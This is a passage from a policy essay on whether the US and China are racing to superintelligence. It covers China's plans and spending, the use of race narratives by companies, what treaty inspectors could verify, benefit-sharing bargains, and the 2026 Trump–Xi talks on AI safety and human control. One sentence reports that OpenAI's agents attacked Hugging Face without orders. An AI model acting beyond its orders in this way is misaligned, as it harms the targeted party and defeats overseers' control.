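Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore be as useful as inspecting its data centres. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

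Some people think human extinction would be far worse than defeat. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. If joining a race would make disaster much more likely, someone who thinks this way may want to hold back even when a rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

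### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the United States may be starting an AI race in which China is not competing. He writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke add in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon.

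China's published plans support his view. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Its main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

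Spending also suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's compute into one large project, as it probably would if it were racing.

China's developers are more ambitious than its official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. But Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AI needs a body to act in the physical world.

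Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the army is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a year earlier, Paul Triolo wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced AI had little or no connection with the army. Both accounts could be largely correct, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an army can use them without any special relationship with the company.

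Some evidence against an AI race has become less reassuring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, partly because researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and a Bank of China plan to invest one trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. Anthropic says Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

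The lack of a huge state project is better evidence than the published plans, because a government can leave a secret out of a plan more easily than it can hide an enormous data centre. But the lack of such a project may only mean China doesn't have enough chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China's focus on adoption suits a country with fewer advanced chips and plenty of industry. If so, China's aims might change if its chip supply improved.

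Even if China's leaders have no plan to build superintelligence, Chinese companies could reach it soon after American ones by following them closely. Skeptics have a good case that China has not been sprinting towards AGI, but the United States can't safely assume it could pause for long without being overtaken.

### Who gains from the story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues also studied how technology companies have used the idea of a race in Washington. Yi-Ling Liu, one of the colleagues, described their findings in Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would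 "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, and cited China in support of every proposal.

The danger may be real despite these examples, and the companies want different things. Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia says the United States will win by selling more of them. Officials should be suspicious of arguments that serve the business of the company making them. But China's government also has an interest in this debate, since export controls are harder to justify if Americans believe that China is not racing.

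Talk of a race could also start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

Triolo fears that each government will eventually react to what it thinks the other is close to achieving, and that China might even act against Taiwan for this reason. He points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

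In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, David Edelman of MIT takes a position between the two camps. He says that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, but that this belief does not motivate most American policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival.

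### What could inspectors check?

A treaty to limit AI would need some way to detect violations. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment, which is hard to hide, but the ideas behind it are much easier to conceal.

| What a treaty might limit | How easily outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| Large data centres | Fairly easily, since satellites can see them being built |
| Electricity use | Fairly easily for large sites |
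| Advanced chips | In part, because few companies make them but smugglers move them |
| What a data centre is computing | Only with inspectors inside or chips that report on their own use |
| Better algorithms | Hardly at all |
| Research on small, scattered computers | Hardly at all |

A site with 100,000 advanced chips might use about 150 megawatts, as much as 120,000 American homes use. Katzke and Futerman therefore think neither country could reliably keep a superintelligence project secret. They suggest combining satellite images with outside auditors, whistleblowers and devices built into chips. Whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones, because an American engineer can talk to a newspaper at much less risk. For this reason, the United States might insist on more inspections than China would need.

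Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, consider this the main reason arms control is so rare. A state has to show enough to prove that it is keeping its promise, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. An inspector who checks that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also find out how the army uses the centre.

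This problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout an economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI in general fits that description, so Katzke and Futerman would limit only the most advanced projects, which they expect to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. In 2026 this looks optimistic. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to millions of customers, so inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from one for the next version of ChatGPT.

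Better algorithms would make checking harder every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and researchers halve that number each year. After three years it would take 12,500 chips, and the data centre would use less than 20 megawatts. Inspectors looking for giant sites would miss it. The limit would have to keep falling, and eventually it would cover computers that many businesses own. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

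A treaty based on chips and data centres could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. The delay would be valuable if people used it to learn how to control advanced AI. Otherwise, the world would face much the same danger later, with more countries able to cause it.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement, since a country that wants to avoid a race has no reason to start one. This is true only if every government sees the race as a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions for countries that break the treaty, which would also deter a government that thought it could win safely.

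### Benefits in return for restraint

A country might accept limits more readily if it got something in return. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", partly because they could not win a fight.

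Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear power. The bargain has mostly held, but sharing a technology can spread the danger. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

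An AI supplier can share the technology's benefits without handing it over, by letting other countries use a model that stays on the supplier's computers. This is safer for the supplier but worse for the customer, who can lose access at any time, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

The offer might appeal to a country that could never build a frontier model. It is much less attractive to China, which can build nearly equal models itself and would have to trust its main rival not to cut it off. Triolo expects a "rude awakening" for anyone who counts on China accepting such terms. Stafford and Trager find a similar difficulty in their model, where such a deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is within certain ranges.

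A bargain between equals would be easier for China to accept. Each country would hold back its most dangerous projects, let the other verify that it had done so, and share what it learned about safety. Neither would have to admit defeat, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead, which Anthropic thinks is what would persuade China to negotiate.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

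When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

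If a swarm of American agents attacked a Chinese company without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials could use such a channel to explain quickly that it was an accident. This would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but it would not slow the race.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 19th, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi again called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety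 was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the new agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that someone switches on a drone that then chooses its own. Neither government has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes.

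Xi has been more willing than Trump to call for safeguards in public. That could mean China would accept limits, but a country that is behind also has reason to want the leader to slow down. Washington could find out whether he means it by making a specific proposal for inspections, and would give up little by doing so.

Other countries are doing more than waiting for the two leaders. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected these bodies to split into rival camps, but found them moving towards similar goals, such as holding people accountable for what AI decides and protecting personal data. These goals are easier to agree on than a limit on superintelligence because they don't require any country to give up a chance to dominate the others.

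On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal came four days after Trump rejected global rules, and it does not oblige any government to act. Countries could write a framework without the United States, but it would not bind the companies that build the most capable models.
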